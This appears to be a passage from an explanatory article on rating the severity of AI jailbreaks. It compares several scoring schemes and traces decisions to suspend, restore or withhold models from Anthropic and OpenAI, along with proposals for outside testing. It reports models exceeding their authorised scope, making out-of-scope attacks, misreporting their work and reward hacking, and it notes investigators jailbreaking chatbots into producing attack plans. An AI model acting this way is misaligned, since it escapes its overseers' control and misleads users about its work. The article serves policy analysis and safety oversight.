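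The Forum treats capability gain as the most important dimension, and Tom's Hardware reports that it acts as both a floor and a ceiling for the rest. The ceiling would keep the first jailbreak in this example from being rated high just because it is easy to find and use, and the floor would keep the second from being rated low just because few people can find it. A jailbreak with no capability gain is outside the scale's purpose, though the Forum stresses that a rating of zero does not mean it is harmless. Developers should still handle it under their ordinary policies and security ratings.

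Kumari writes in *Explained* that the Forum plans to test the framework against different jailbreaks and is accepting public comments until 21 December 2026. The Forum advises people not to rely on the framework in the meantime. The framework, like Anthropic's draft, covers only cyber jailbreaks, so a jailbreak that produced instructions for a biological weapon would not be rated on either scale.

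An older scoring system would treat many of the same jailbreaks differently. 0DIN, which collects reports of jailbreaks, scores each one out of 10 with this formula:

score = 10 × (0.25 × vendors + 0.15 × models + 0.30 × subjects + 0.30 × fidelity)

The first three terms are the shares of tested companies, models and harmful subjects for which the technique works. Fidelity is the quality of the output. In the example from 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a technique that works on 3 of 5 companies' products, 7 of 10 models and 2 of 3 subjects, with 80% fidelity, scores 6.95.

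0DIN's formula does not account for whether the output gives an attacker anything new, so a technique that works on every company's models gets a higher score. The same technique may get a lower score on the newer scales, because an attacker who can get the same help from many models gains little from any one of them. 0DIN's score is useful for judging how general a weakness is, but the newer scales are better for deciding which flaw a developer should fix first.

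### Who does the rating, and against what baseline

Both newer scales rely heavily on the judgement of the people who apply them, who will often work for the company whose model has the flaw. Anthropic's rule against lowering a rating offers some protection, but it does little if the developer gives the jailbreak a zero for capability gain, because the lowest allowed rating is then CJS-0. Scoring capability gain requires testing what other models can do, and the developer chooses which models to test and how thoroughly.

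A developer can also decide that a finding is not a jailbreak. When a researcher claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5, an Anthropic spokesperson told SecurityWeek that the researcher's post did not show a jailbreak. The spokesperson said that a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like bioweapons or a sophisticated cyberattack. The distinction is sensible, since the researcher had apparently overcome only the model's own refusals and not the separate classifiers. But Anthropic was applying its own definition, and it had the most to lose from a successful jailbreak.

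Outside reports would make developers' self-assessments easier to check, but a severity scale can rate only the flaws that people report. AI Frontiers criticises the present arrangements in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Anthropic has opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws, where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic reviews the submissions itself.

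The moving baseline is harder to fix. Suppose only one company's model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, and its safeguards normally block this use. A jailbreak that unlocks the ability gets a high score for capability gain. A year later, a competitor releases a poorly protected model with the same ability, and the jailbreak's score drops to zero. The zero is a correct guide to the first company's priorities, because fixing the jailbreak would no longer keep the ability from attackers. But more people can now attack hospitals than when the score was high.

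The moving baseline is more reassuring for Log4Shell than it would be in this case. Since 2021, vendors have updated scanners to detect the vulnerability and many organisations have fixed it, so the danger to them has fallen along with the capability gain. When the baseline moves because other models have become better at attacking, hospitals may be no better protected than before.

The meaning of the top score on the Forum's scale also changes over time. A score of 3 means that a jailbroken model performs like one without safeguards, and unprotected models become more capable every year, so a 3 in 2028 could mean far more damage than a 3 in 2026. Anthropic's top score is tied to the work of human experts, which should change more slowly.

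CVSS avoids some of this confusion by separating a base score, which describes the flaw itself and does not change over time, from other scores that reflect current conditions. Log4Shell's base score has been 10 out of 10 since 2021. A jailbreak scale could likewise give separate scores for how much harm the unlocked ability could do and how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers already have. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) had already called the choice of baseline an open question, and said that public discussion is needed to decide which trade-offs between risk and benefit are acceptable.

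### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, soon after Fable 5 returned, and said it had mitigated the universal jailbreaks AISI reported. The model stayed available. AI Frontiers cites it as the latest leading model to help with cyberattacks under a universal jailbreak.

On the public evidence, GPT-5.6 Sol had shown the more serious kind of flaw, yet people lost access to Fable 5. A difference in what the two models can do once jailbroken might justify this. A universal jailbreak of a less capable model may do less harm than a narrow jailbreak of a model that can find flaws no other model can. But Amazon's report did not show such an ability in use, and the government has not published a comparison of the two models.

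In late September, OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because, in words quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), it was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization". OpenAI was also dissatisfied with how the model reported its work to users. The model showed these flaws without an attacker, and banning accounts and checking identities do little when the user may be entirely honest. The remaining options are to limit what the model can access or to train it better.

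The decisions imply quite different standards:

| Decision | Who made it | Standard it implies |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend Fable 5 | US government | One bypass may be enough to stop access to a very capable model, at least while officials investigate |
| Restore Fable 5 | US government and Anthropic | The known bypass needs a fix and the safeguards must be strong, but more jailbreaks may exist |
| Release GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | The developer must respond to each reported universal jailbreak, but need not show that there are no others |
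| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | The model must keep to its authorised task well enough to satisfy the developer |

None of these standards includes a public number. When OpenAI explained why it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, it did not say how often the model had exceeded its authority or how often would have been acceptable. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month, and that model had made many out-of-scope attacks in AISI's tests with the classifiers switched off. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the two decisions whether the newer model was worse or OpenAI had become stricter.

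On 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead. According to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language report, OpenAI rates the model's cyber risk as critical and its biological and chemical risk as high. It is also the company's first public model with a high rating for its ability to speed up AI development. OpenAI responded by extending its monitoring and tightening its filters, so even a critical rating did not prevent release. Bloomberg adds that OpenAI had paused training of its most capable systems and resumed it only after cutting off their internet access. This protects outsiders even if a model still tries to leave its task.

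In December, Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched a public tracker of safety risks that provided some independent results for the new model. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of reward hacking, at 0.8% across 25 scenarios, compared with 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, a successor to Fable 5, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The low rate does not settle whether OpenAI has fixed the flaw that kept GPT-6.1 Astra from release, because a model that finishes its task honestly may still exceed its authority along the way. Gray Swan (2026) says that it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes, though it also carries out private evaluations for AI companies.

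### Proposals for outside standards

The US government has begun building a more regular process than the one it used for Fable 5. In early August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking capabilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). Anthropic had promised in June to give officials earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and it wants binding rules for all leading developers. Even in its statement against the suspension, it said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

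Pressure for mandatory testing increased in November, when the Government Accountability Office, Congress's investigative agency, published a covert test of the four most widely used chatbots. Homeland Security Newswire's *A Weak First Lock* (2026) reports that all four initially refused to help plan an attack, but that investigators used known jailbreak techniques to get a viable plan from each in under 12 hours. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the test, promised an early hearing and raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release. The test used consumer versions from the spring of 2026, so the results do not show how newer safeguards would have performed. The article also argues that how much the failure matters depends on the other defences between a plan and an attack, and that most of these are unfinished.

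*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, would take the job of rating models away from developers. Within six months, government agencies and national laboratories would define hazard levels for AI covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. They would also specify the safeguards each level requires, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check compliance. The proposal is based on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories.

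Fixed hazard levels would answer both objections to the developers' scales, since a model's level would not fall just because a competitor had released something equally dangerous. They would still need a measure of how well each safeguard works. An inspector can check whether a laboratory has the required airlock, but a rule that only required developers to install a safety classifier would accept one that an expert gets past in ten minutes as well as one that takes seven hours to get past.
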